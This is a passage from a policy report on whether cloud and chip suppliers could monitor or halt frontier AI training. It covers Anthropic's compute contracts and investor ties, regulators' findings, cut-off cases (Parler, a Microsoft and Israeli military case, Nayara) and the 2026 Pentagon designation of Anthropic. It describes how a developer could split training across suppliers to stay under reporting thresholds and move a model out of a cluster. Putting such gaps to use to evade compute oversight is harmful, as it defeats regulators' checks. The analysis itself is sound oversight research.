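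Officials could use a similar approval to protect safety terms in an infrastructure contract. They could require the companies to publish those terms, report any missed review and get an outsider's consent before weakening them. The contract could also give that outsider the right to enforce the terms in court. Microsoft and OpenAI would have little reason to accept these conditions voluntarily, because they would lose the freedom to renegotiate, which both used in 2025 and 2026. The companies might have accepted them in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the two states' approval to complete its restructuring.

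## Suppliers that own shares in their customers, and developers that own their data centres

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it and develop AI models of their own. A supplier is likely to restrain a developer only if it can afford to lose the business and has a reason to risk it. Very little frontier compute comes from suppliers that clearly meet both conditions. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division mostly use their own machines, so no outside cloud company could stop most of their work.

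### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

In September 2026 Reuters reported, from a confidential draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, largely under deals it could not cancel (KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). The public filings gave a higher total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases by 2 November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

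Anthropic's firmest promises are minimum payments to three cloud companies, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The table takes the amounts and yearly averages from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and the revenue shares from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum payment | End of term | Average per year | Share of supplier's yearly revenue |
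|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 2033 | $16.5 billion | 4.1 per cent |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 2036 | $11.0 billion | 1.5 per cent |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 2033 | $6.7 billion | 2.1 per cent |

These minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investor website's count of signed compute contracts, classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, about half of the company's own total. Anthropic also expects to pay between $125 billion and $150 billion for more of Google's chips from 2028 to 2031. The amount depends on delivery, and Anthropic leaves it out of its table of obligations.

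Anthropic can end any of the three cloud agreements only if the supplier commits a material breach and does not fix it. It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. Kahn points out that Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

These terms limit Anthropic's right to leave, but they do not show when a supplier may suspend service. If Amazon switched off Anthropic's machines without a clear right to do so, that would probably be a material breach, and Anthropic might then be able to end a contract worth at least $110 billion. A supplier would therefore take a large legal risk by acting on a serious but disputed safety concern.

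### Large shareholdings without votes

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings in its accounts at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, with $92.5 billion in preferred shares and $146.2 billion in notes that can convert into shares.

Amazon valued the two holdings at about $56.40 and $79.44 per ordinary share. When Anthropic (2026) completed its public share sale on 20 November, the price was $83. Amazon's holdings at that price come to roughly

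(92.5 ÷ 56.40 + 146.2 ÷ 79.44) × 83 ≈ $289 billion.

This treats all the notes as shares, although Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 per cent unless Amazon waives the limit. Google has a similar cap of 14.99 per cent. Google bought about $10 billion of preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

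The business partners' shares in Anthropic mostly carry no votes, although such large investors would normally have a say in who runs the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. If Amazon thought Anthropic was training a dangerous model, it could not use its shares to replace the chief executive and would have to rely on persuasion, its contracts or its control of the machines.

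Amazon and Google can also influence Anthropic through money they have promised but not yet paid. Google has offered up to $20 billion more through 2030, and Amazon up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion. Google's money depends on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in its compute agreements with other companies, while Amazon's depends on milestones for compute capacity. Google can defer the part tied to revenue targets. These conditions concern commercial progress, so a developer that ignored a bad safety test could still collect the money. But the contracts show that investors can tie funding to measurable events, which could include the completion of an outside safety test.

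### How these ties affect a supplier's willingness to act

Amazon has far more at stake as an investor in Anthropic than as its cloud provider. Losing Anthropic's minimum payments would cost Amazon an average of $11 billion a year, about 1.5 per cent of its revenue. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $29 billion, more than two and a half years of those payments. If Amazon publicly announced that it had stopped a training run on safety grounds, it could easily cause such a fall.

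The shareholding also gives Amazon a reason to care about safety, because an AI disaster could destroy most of Anthropic's value. Such an investor would probably raise its concerns privately and early, and avoid visibly interrupting service for as long as possible. That could work well if Anthropic listened, but it would be less useful to a regulator that needed the supplier to report a problem or cut off service promptly.

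Committed revenue matters more to smaller suppliers than to larger ones. The network company Akamai has a seven-year, $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic, whose yearly value is about 39 per cent of Akamai's annual revenue. Losing it would be a crisis for Akamai, whereas Google and Amazon could absorb the loss of a much larger contract. But the big cloud companies also earn money by selling access to Claude, so acting against Anthropic would upset many of their own business customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces provided 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes.

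A supplier that sells Claude through its marketplace could also take the milder step of no longer offering a particular model to its customers, without shutting down Anthropic's training machines. This would reduce the use of a dangerous model and cost Anthropic revenue, although customers could still buy access elsewhere.

A supplier that competes with its customer is more willing to refuse it service, but its reasons for refusing are harder to trust. If Google cut off Anthropic, it could use the chips for its own Gemini models and slow a competitor. If it then said that Claude was unsafe, outsiders would reasonably suspect a commercial motive, as they would if SpaceX used its right to end its contracts. Anthropic could bring an antitrust complaint as well as a contract claim, so Google's lawyers might advise against refusing service even if the safety concern were sincere.

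Some suppliers are also creditors. Broadcom, which leases chip equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if issued during a breach period, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Broadcom took the equipment away, it would endanger its own repayment, and a lender in that position usually wants a struggling customer to keep operating.

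### How much compute comes from an independent supplier

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI. About $250 billion is with Microsoft, a large shareholder, about $138 billion is with Amazon, which planned to invest in OpenAI, and about $300 billion is with Oracle. Those three suppliers account for roughly 94 per cent of the total.

Oracle comes closest to independence, since it has no well-known frontier model to protect. But all of the AI contract value that AIStockWire records for Oracle comes from OpenAI. If Oracle refused to serve OpenAI, it would have to find other customers for an enormous amount of equipment, so it has little incentive to refuse.

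The site counts $671.5 billion in commitments by Anthropic. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up about 41 per cent of this, and the contracts with SpaceX, a competitor, make up another 18 per cent at their maximum value. The rest includes contracts with companies such as Akamai that depend heavily on Anthropic's business. The money is promised over many years and some of the machines do not exist yet, so these figures are only an approximate guide to the compute in use today. The figures still suggest that a regulator should not expect many suppliers to confront a frontier developer voluntarily.

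### Chips built for the partnership

Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with AI chips they designed themselves, Amazon's Trainium and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic has worked with Amazon's chip engineers on Trainium. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity.

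A developer has to adapt its software to each type of chip to use it efficiently. If Amazon withdrew its machines, Anthropic might need weeks of engineering work to make a training program written for Trainium run efficiently on Nvidia chips, even if replacement chips were available. Custom chips therefore increase the damage a supplier could do by cutting off service.

Amazon also depends on Anthropic, because it has designed its chips partly around Anthropic's needs and uses the results to attract other customers. Google depends less on Anthropic, since its own AI teams use TPUs on a huge scale and could take over any that Anthropic stopped using.

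### What American investigators found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered all five companies to provide information, using a power that lets it study a market without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff reviewed internal documents and answers submitted up to September 2024. The FTC published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

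The study removed or combined many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership had a particular term. It describes several rights that could help a supplier influence or supervise a developer:

- In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer.
- At least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions.
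- At least one developer could not release a model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.
- At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information.
- Some cloud companies had access to model designs, development methods and testing processes.

At least one partnership also let employees work inside the other company. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An engineer who helps train a model can learn far more about it than a provider can from power readings and bills. Some suppliers may therefore be able to answer questions about a developer's work that an ordinary cloud provider could not.

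But the companies negotiated this access for commercial reasons. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and another saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models became competitive. A developer has good reason to restrict a supplier that might copy its methods. If the law also required the supplier's engineers to report safety concerns, the developer might stop giving them access. A regulator could reduce this problem by sending its own evaluators, who would not be building a rival model.

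FTC staff also examined what they called circular spending, in which a developer uses much of a cloud company's investment to buy that company's services. This reduces the investor's risk, because part of the money comes back as revenue and the data centres remain useful if the developer fails. One cloud company wrote that it could resell the equipment or use it internally. This made the early partnerships easier to leave than the present ones. At the time of the study, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had publicly committed to spend at least $4 billion on cloud services. By late 2026, Anthropic's commitment was more than six times Amazon's total investment.

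FTC staff reached no conclusion in the study about whether the partnerships were legal. They warned that the partnerships might make it harder for developers to change suppliers, or lead cloud companies to limit the computing power available to their partners' competitors. Both concerns are about competition, and the staff did not examine whether a supplier would stop unsafe training.

### What the UK regulator decided

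The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether Amazon and Google had gained "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that can make a deal count as a merger under UK law. A company can have it without owning a majority of another company's shares if it can influence that company's strategy and commercial goals.

The CMA considered whether parts of Amazon's partnership gave Amazon material influence, but did not decide, because the deal failed a separate test that merger law also requires. In *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), the CMA announced on 19 November 2024 that Google's partnership did not qualify for investigation either, but this time it found that Google lacked material influence. The law firm Weil reports that the CMA relied particularly on Google's agreements to supply compute and distribute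 Claude not being exclusive.

Competition regulators want a developer to have alternatives so that no cloud company can control it, but those alternatives also make it harder for a cloud company to stop dangerous work. The decision is two years old and concerns a much smaller relationship. Google's later investments and spending agreements do not prove that it now has material influence, but they are a good reason to reassess whether it does.

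### Developers that supply themselves

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. They rent some of it to OpenAI and Anthropic and keep some for their own AI teams. Most other frontier developers can train a model without asking a cloud provider for permission.

Google is the most self-sufficient, since most of its compute comes from chips it designs, in data centres it runs. Meta and SpaceX buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia but operate their own large clusters. Meta also has $65.2 billion of contracts to rent outside compute, by AIStockWire's count, and Google rents chips from SpaceX. A supplier could cut off access to the rented machines, but the developer would keep its own and could move its most important training there.

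Nvidia or TSMC could withhold the next chips from a developer that owns its data centres, but could not stop a training run already under way. An electricity company could cut the power if a bill went unpaid or the grid was in danger, but it would not normally have any right to judge what the computers were doing. Many large sites also have their own generators.

Heim and colleagues' proposal covers in-house compute, so a government that adopted it would require Google's cloud division to report on Google's AI division. The two divisions share senior management, so the government would have to rely heavily on the proposal's inspections and whistleblower schemes to check those reports. At SpaceX, which Musk controls, a data-centre manager could hardly refuse an instruction to continue training.

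Rules that applied only to rented compute would favour companies that own their machines. Anthropic might face a shutdown clause that did not bind Google, its supplier and competitor. Over time, such rules could encourage developers to build their own data centres, leaving less frontier training for cloud providers to oversee.

### Who could stop the machines at a Stargate site

Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, falls between renting and owning. OpenAI plans the sites around its own needs, but other companies own most of what is on them. At the Abilene site, Lancium, an energy company, provides the land and the grid connection. A joint venture between Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, owns the buildings, and JPMorgan Chase lent much of the money for construction.

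The contracts between these companies are mostly private. The table gives the grounds on which companies in each role can usually act.

| Role | Company | Usual ground for acting | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | Unpaid rent or another breach of the lease | A claim against the building owners, with eviction as a last resort |
| Building owner | The Crusoe joint venture | Oracle's failure to pay rent | Loss of the buildings after notice |
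| Lender | JPMorgan Chase | Missed loan payments | A new owner or manager for the buildings |
| Operator | Crusoe | Fire, electrical danger or a grid emergency | An immediate loss of power to some or all machines |
| Cloud seller | Oracle | Terms agreed with OpenAI | Suspension of OpenAI's access |

Most of these rights protect payments or the physical site. A bank that took over the buildings would probably keep the computers running, because Oracle's rent repays the loan. Crusoe's emergency powers concern the safety of the building. It could cut the power if a transformer were overheating, but would have no similar reason to do so if OpenAI had skipped a safety test.

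Oracle can shut out OpenAI alone, but it is unknown whether its contract lets it do so on safety grounds, because most of OpenAI's compute contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire. A government that wanted a training order enforced at Abilene would do best to name Oracle in it, with Crusoe as a backup if Oracle refused. It would need a statute that gave it this power.

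### Which countries host enough compute to make rules

A government can most easily regulate people and machines inside its borders. In 2024, Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins mapped where governments could do this by recording where the largest public cloud companies offered AI chips. They classed countries that host chips suitable for developing advanced models as "Compute North", those whose chips are better suited to running finished models as "Compute South", and those with no public cloud AI chips as "Compute Desert".

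A Compute North country could require local data centres to report large training runs or stop them. A Compute South country could set conditions for running models on local machines, but it would have little training to regulate. A country with no AI cloud could still regulate the products sold to its citizens, though it would need another government's help to regulate the computers they run on.

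The map shows only where public cloud companies offer chips, so it leaves out private clusters, including those that Meta and SpaceX use for their own models. A cloud region with a few hundred advanced chips could not replace the Abilene site. The number of countries that could interrupt a frontier training run is therefore much smaller than the number with suitable chips. The United States has the strongest position because it is home to most of the largest known sites and to the companies that own them. Individual states also have some power. Texas could impose duties on the operator at Abilene, and Tennessee could impose them on SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, unless federal law prevented it.

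Location is only one source of a government's authority over a data centre. An American company that runs a data centre in Malaysia has to consider both governments' rules, and the November 2026 export rule applies to foreign operators through the chips they buy. If Malaysia ordered the American company to continue a service that the United States wanted stopped, the company would have to break one country's rules or find a way to leave the contract.

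### When a developer uses several suppliers

Anthropic deliberately uses several suppliers. In an announcement published by its investor GIC, a Singaporean state fund, Anthropic listed new agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX. It added that Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms. Each new supplier makes Anthropic less vulnerable to delays, price rises and broken machines, and makes it harder for any one supplier to enforce a rule on the company.

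Suppose a developer gets a quarter of its compute from each of four suppliers and uses half of the total for training. If one supplier withdraws, the developer keeps 75 per cent of its capacity and could continue training at full speed by cutting its other work in half. The withdrawal would do real harm, mostly to the developer's customers, without stopping the project the supplier was worried about.

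Anthropic could not move work between its suppliers quite so freely, because they use different chips. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, so Amazon may have more power over the next Claude model than its share of Anthropic's spending suggests.

Using several suppliers also hides the size of a project from each of them. A developer might train a model on Amazon's chips, generate synthetic training data on Google's and run the model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks on Microsoft's. If the three jobs took 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU threshold. Each supplier would count fewer operations than the threshold, and their share of the work might look like inference to Google and Microsoft.

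The developer knows the total and could report it, but to check the report, a regulator would need records from all three companies and would need to know that there were no other suppliers. A legal duty to name every supplier would help, as would a common format for usage records. Antitrust law may stop the suppliers from pooling their records themselves.

An order to stop training would face the same difficulty. Amazon and Google might each hesitate to act alone if they expected the other to take over the work. A government could avoid this by ordering every supplier to stop the project on the same day, and ordering the developer to do the same on any machines it owned.

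## Cases where a provider cut off a customer or a government pressed it to

Cloud providers have cut off a social network over violent posts, an Israeli military unit over surveillance recordings and an Indian oil refiner over economic sanctions. These cases show how providers learn about a breach, how long they take to act and how easily the customer moves elsewhere. None of these customers was training a frontier model. In 2026, however, American officials told defence contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and those contractors included the companies that supply much of its computing power.

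### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network, popular with American conservatives, that removed as few posts as possible. It began renting servers from AWS in June 2018 under the standard customer agreement, which made Parler responsible for what its users posted. The agreement also required Parler to follow AWS's acceptable use policy, which banned "illegal, harmful, or offensive" content.

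Amazon Web Services (AWS) learned of violent posts on Parler from members of the public, who began reporting them in November 2020, according to its *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021). On 17 November, AWS sent Parler two examples and asked how it handled such posts. Over the next seven weeks, AWS sent more than 100 others, including calls to form militias and assassinate politicians, according to its court filing *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021). Parler removed some of them, though often slowly.

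Violent posts on Parler increased after supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Parler told AWS that it had a backlog of 26,000 reported posts and planned to use volunteers to moderate the site. AWS did not believe this would work, and on 9 January it gave notice that it would suspend Parler just before midnight the next day. Parler had received its first warning 54 days before the suspension, but it had little more than a day to prepare for losing its servers.

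Parler sued on 11 January and asked the court to restore its service while the case continued. It relied on a clause that gave either side 30 days to correct a material breach before the other could terminate. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend a customer for any breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused the request on 21 January. In her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), she pointed out that Parler had not denied breaking the agreement and was therefore unlikely to win on this claim.

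Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor. Rothstein found no evidence that the two companies had acted together, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction" but admitted that money could compensate for much of the harm, which weakened its case for an urgent order. Rothstein also rejected the argument that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent posts. Her preliminary ruling did not decide the underlying claims. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued AWS in a Washington state court, according to JURIST's *Parler files new suit against Amazon after withdrawing previous suit* (2021).

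Law professor Eric Goldman and a co-author discussed the ruling in *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Goldman's blog. The co-author thought the result was legally easy but felt unfair, because a 30-day notice period means little if the provider can avoid it by pointing to any breach. He also doubted that AWS treated all its customers this strictly, and suspected that the riot and bad publicity had influenced the decision. Goldman had less sympathy for Parler, which had chosen to depend on one supplier for an essential service.

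AWS seldom acts against customers over content. In 2020, when it had millions of customers, it acted against prohibited content on about 75 accounts, excluding spam, malware and phishing. It told Congress that it had not terminated any customer over content since 2017. Even in Parler's case, it suspended only the services that kept the site online, and it preserved the company's data so that Parler could move it. AWS employees made the decision and would have heard any appeal.

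Parler's chief executive predicted that the site would be offline for less than 12 hours, because the company had avoided relying on Amazon's proprietary technology. Ten days later it had only a basic web page, which depended on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). Parler returned on 15 February, five weeks after the suspension, on SkySilk, a smaller American host. NPR's *After Weeks Of Being Offline, Parler Finds A New Web Host* (2021) described the site as very slow and closed to new users, and its mobile service did not seem to work. Parler's reputation was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of servers, because ordinary web hosting was not scarce.

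### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Sources told the journalists that the system collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The project began after a 2021 meeting between Satya Nadella and the unit's commander, according to a later Guardian article republished by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

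Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and noted that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the recordings or any other customer content. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including records of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

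On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's first report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without violating its customers' privacy.

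Privacy probably only partly explains why Microsoft's headquarters learned of the problem so late. The Guardian's investigation found that Microsoft had worked with the unit on its plan to move intelligence material to Azure, so some employees must have known a good deal about the project. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, published in May 2026, reports that Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The head of that office and several managers responsible for governance left.

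Microsoft continued to do business with the rest of the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation among the products the company still supplies. Microsoft also continues to help protect Israel from cyberattacks. The military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them.

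The recordings had apparently left Microsoft's data centre more than a month before the company acted. The Guardian's sources said that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report, and planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. An Israeli security official told AP that Microsoft's decision would not damage the military's operations. The official had an obvious reason to say so, but the timing of the transfer makes the claim plausible. Lawfare cites the case as evidence that private companies can use a "kill switch" to limit state surveillance, but it is weaker evidence if the data had already been moved.

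AWS might have had less power than Microsoft to cut the unit off. Amazon and Google won a large Israeli government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, in 2021. According to a report summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, leaked documents indicate that the contract bars both companies from suspending Israeli government bodies and military units, even for breaking their terms of service. It is unclear whether the recordings would come under that contract. But Israeli officials had evidently foreseen the risk of a cut-off four years before Microsoft's decision, and were important enough customers to negotiate protection against it.

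The decision may also have lost Microsoft other work. Globes cites estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google by May 2026, leaving Microsoft with mainly simple applications. The units' contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. Other cloud companies could easily conclude that they would lose business by asking government customers awkward questions.

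Microsoft has since begun changing how it reviews national-security contracts before signing them. It has also created a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. The channel may do more than the contract reviews to uncover violations, because employees who work closely with a customer can learn what it is doing without anyone opening the customer's files.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

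The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-largest oil refinery. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in new sanctions against Russia, and four days later Microsoft stopped its services to the company. Employees lost access to their Outlook email and Teams messages, and Nayara could not reach its own data on Microsoft's systems.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft, an American company, had acted on its own interpretation of European sanctions when neither US nor Indian law required it to suspend service. In the meantime, Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* explains that Rediff could help employees communicate but could not recover the messages and files stored with Microsoft.

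Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, eight days after stopping them. It was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the European Union, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The lawsuit probably encouraged Microsoft to act quickly, but those talks may have mattered too.

Nayara withdrew its petition the same day, with the court's permission to return if it had further complaints, according to Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025). A week later, the Delhi High Court's *Order* (2025) allowed Nayara to send Microsoft any grievances and required Microsoft to address them. The court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop the services, because Nayara had withdrawn the petition. Nayara nonetheless described the outcome as a decision in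 its favour, as did the headline of WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025).

### How the three cases differ

| | Parler | Israeli military unit | Nayara Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the provider learned of the problem | Complaints from the public | A newspaper investigation | Published sanctions |
| Time before the cut-off | 54 days from the first warning | 50 days from the first report | Four days from the sanctions |
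| What the provider withdrew | The services that kept the site online | Some storage and AI subscriptions | Email, messaging and access to stored data |
| What the customer did | Returned on another host after five weeks, with a slow site | Reportedly moved the data before the cut-off | Used another email provider and sued; service returned after eight days |

Microsoft acted fastest against Nayara because the sanctions were public and it did not have to investigate anything. By contrast, AWS had to decide whether Parler's moderation was good enough, and Microsoft had to work out what the Israeli unit was storing without looking at the data. Microsoft knew who Nayara was, but it still had to decide what European law required of an American company serving a refinery in India, and its action led to a dispute.

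The customers also depended on their providers in different ways. Parler needed someone willing to host it. The Israeli unit needed storage for a large amount of data and reportedly had a destination in mind. Nayara could replace its email service within days, but only Microsoft held its old messages. A customer with many alternative suppliers can therefore still be in serious trouble if it cannot retrieve its data.

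### What would apply to a cluster of 100,000 chips

None of the three cases began with the provider noticing something suspicious in its power, traffic or usage records. Parler's posts were public, so strangers could find and report them. But a training run produces nothing public until the developer releases or announces the model, so a compute provider would be more likely to hear about a dangerous run from a regulator, an outside evaluator or someone who worked for the developer.

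The provider's records could then help check the allegation, as Microsoft's did. For example, if an employee claimed that a developer was secretly training a very large model at a particular site, the provider could check the size of the project, but not a claim that the model had failed a safety test.

An investigation could also take too long. If a developer ran 100,000 H100-class chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed during a 50-day review like Microsoft's, it could perform

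100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 4,320,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is 17 times the EU threshold and well above the limit of 10²⁶ in SB 1047. Even the four days between the sanctions and Nayara's cut-off would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. To stop a run of this kind, a provider would need the information before training began, or would have to suspend the cluster before investigating. Suspending first would be very expensive if the allegation turned out to be wrong.

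AWS's victory over Parler is a poor guide to how a court would treat a frontier developer. Parler had accepted standard terms that let AWS suspend it immediately for any breach, and it did not deny the breach. But CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI does not let CoreWeave terminate over violations of the acceptable use policy. If CoreWeave shut down a training run on that basis, OpenAI would have a much stronger contract claim than Parler had. The reported terms of Project Nimbus are closer to what a large developer might demand.

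OpenAI might also find it easier than Parler did to get an urgent order. Parler weakened its case by admitting that money could compensate for much of the harm. A developer could argue that a long interruption would let competitors overtake it, and that hospitals or other businesses relied on its models. A judge would weigh these harms against the provider's evidence of danger. In Parler's case, Rothstein could read the violent posts that AWS submitted, and she had just seen the attack on the Capitol. A provider with only chip counts and an anonymous warning would have much less evidence.

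Moving to another supplier would be harder for a frontier developer than for any of the three customers, because few companies have 100,000 spare AI chips on one fast network. Parler, by comparison, could run on a small web host. A cut-off could therefore delay a frontier training run by months, unless the developer had enough capacity with its other suppliers. The model itself would be easy to move, since a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, and Unit 8200 reportedly moved 8,000.

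When AWS cut off Parler, it offered to help the company move its data. If a provider did the same for the developer of a dangerous model, closing the cluster but returning the stored model, the developer could continue training it elsewhere or run it on fewer chips. The developer normally owns the model, so the provider would have little basis for keeping it. To stop people from copying or using the model, an official would need legal authority over the stored files as well as the computing equipment.

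A partial suspension has a similar weakness, because the customer may be able to move the suspended work to the services it keeps. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and kept serving the rest of the Israeli defence ministry. This was less disruptive than ending the whole relationship, but the Israeli military could have moved its surveillance to another subscription. A compute provider could likewise close a developer's training cluster and leave its public inference service running, but the developer might then reduce that service and use the chips for training. To prevent this, the provider would have to watch the remaining machines, and the customer would probably have to agree to more monitoring than its contract allows.

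### The attempt to separate Anthropic from its suppliers

The US government's dispute with Anthropic began over the use of the company's AI by the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company agree by 27 February to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

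The government first responded on 27 February and 3 March, when President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

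Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors that also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell access to Claude. Taken literally, the ban would have made each of them choose between its military business and Anthropic. Using several suppliers would not have protected Anthropic, because the ban would have applied to all three. Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power and many of its customers without any official ordering a data centre to close.

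The formal orders were much narrower. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes two designations that officials made under separate laws. One used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky products from their supply chains. Under it, the department's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The other used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law on military procurement.

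Government lawyers explained the limits of the § 3252 designation in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises what they told the judge:

- The designation did not apply to work on which Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor to one of the department's main contractors.
- Contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies.
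- A contractor with an ordinary licence could even use Claude to write software for a military system, although the department might separately decide to forbid this.

These statements mostly concern contractors that use Claude. When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, Anthropic is Amazon's customer, not its subcontractor on a military project. The table compares the original ban with the formal designations under this interpretation.

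| What a defence contractor might do | Original ban | Formal designations |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Claude as part of a military system | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Use Claude for unrelated commercial work | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Rent computing power to Anthropic | Forbidden | Apparently allowed |

The difference between the announcement and the formal order would have mattered to a supplier deciding whether to keep serving Anthropic. A supplier whose terms, like AWS's, allow termination at a government's request might have relied on the announcement alone to end service. One that wanted to keep Anthropic's business, or whose contract required a binding demand, had good reason to wait for the order.

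The three cloud companies kept working with Anthropic. They had strong reasons to stay because they owned shares in Anthropic and sold Claude. SpaceX, another government contractor, agreed in May to become an Anthropic supplier.

The providers' decision to stay does not show that they would have resisted a binding order. The government's lawyers had narrowed its position, and a court temporarily blocked one of the designations within a month of the first announcement. If the government had clearly banned selling compute to Anthropic and the courts had let the ban take effect, the providers would have faced a much harder test.

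### The courts' split over the designations

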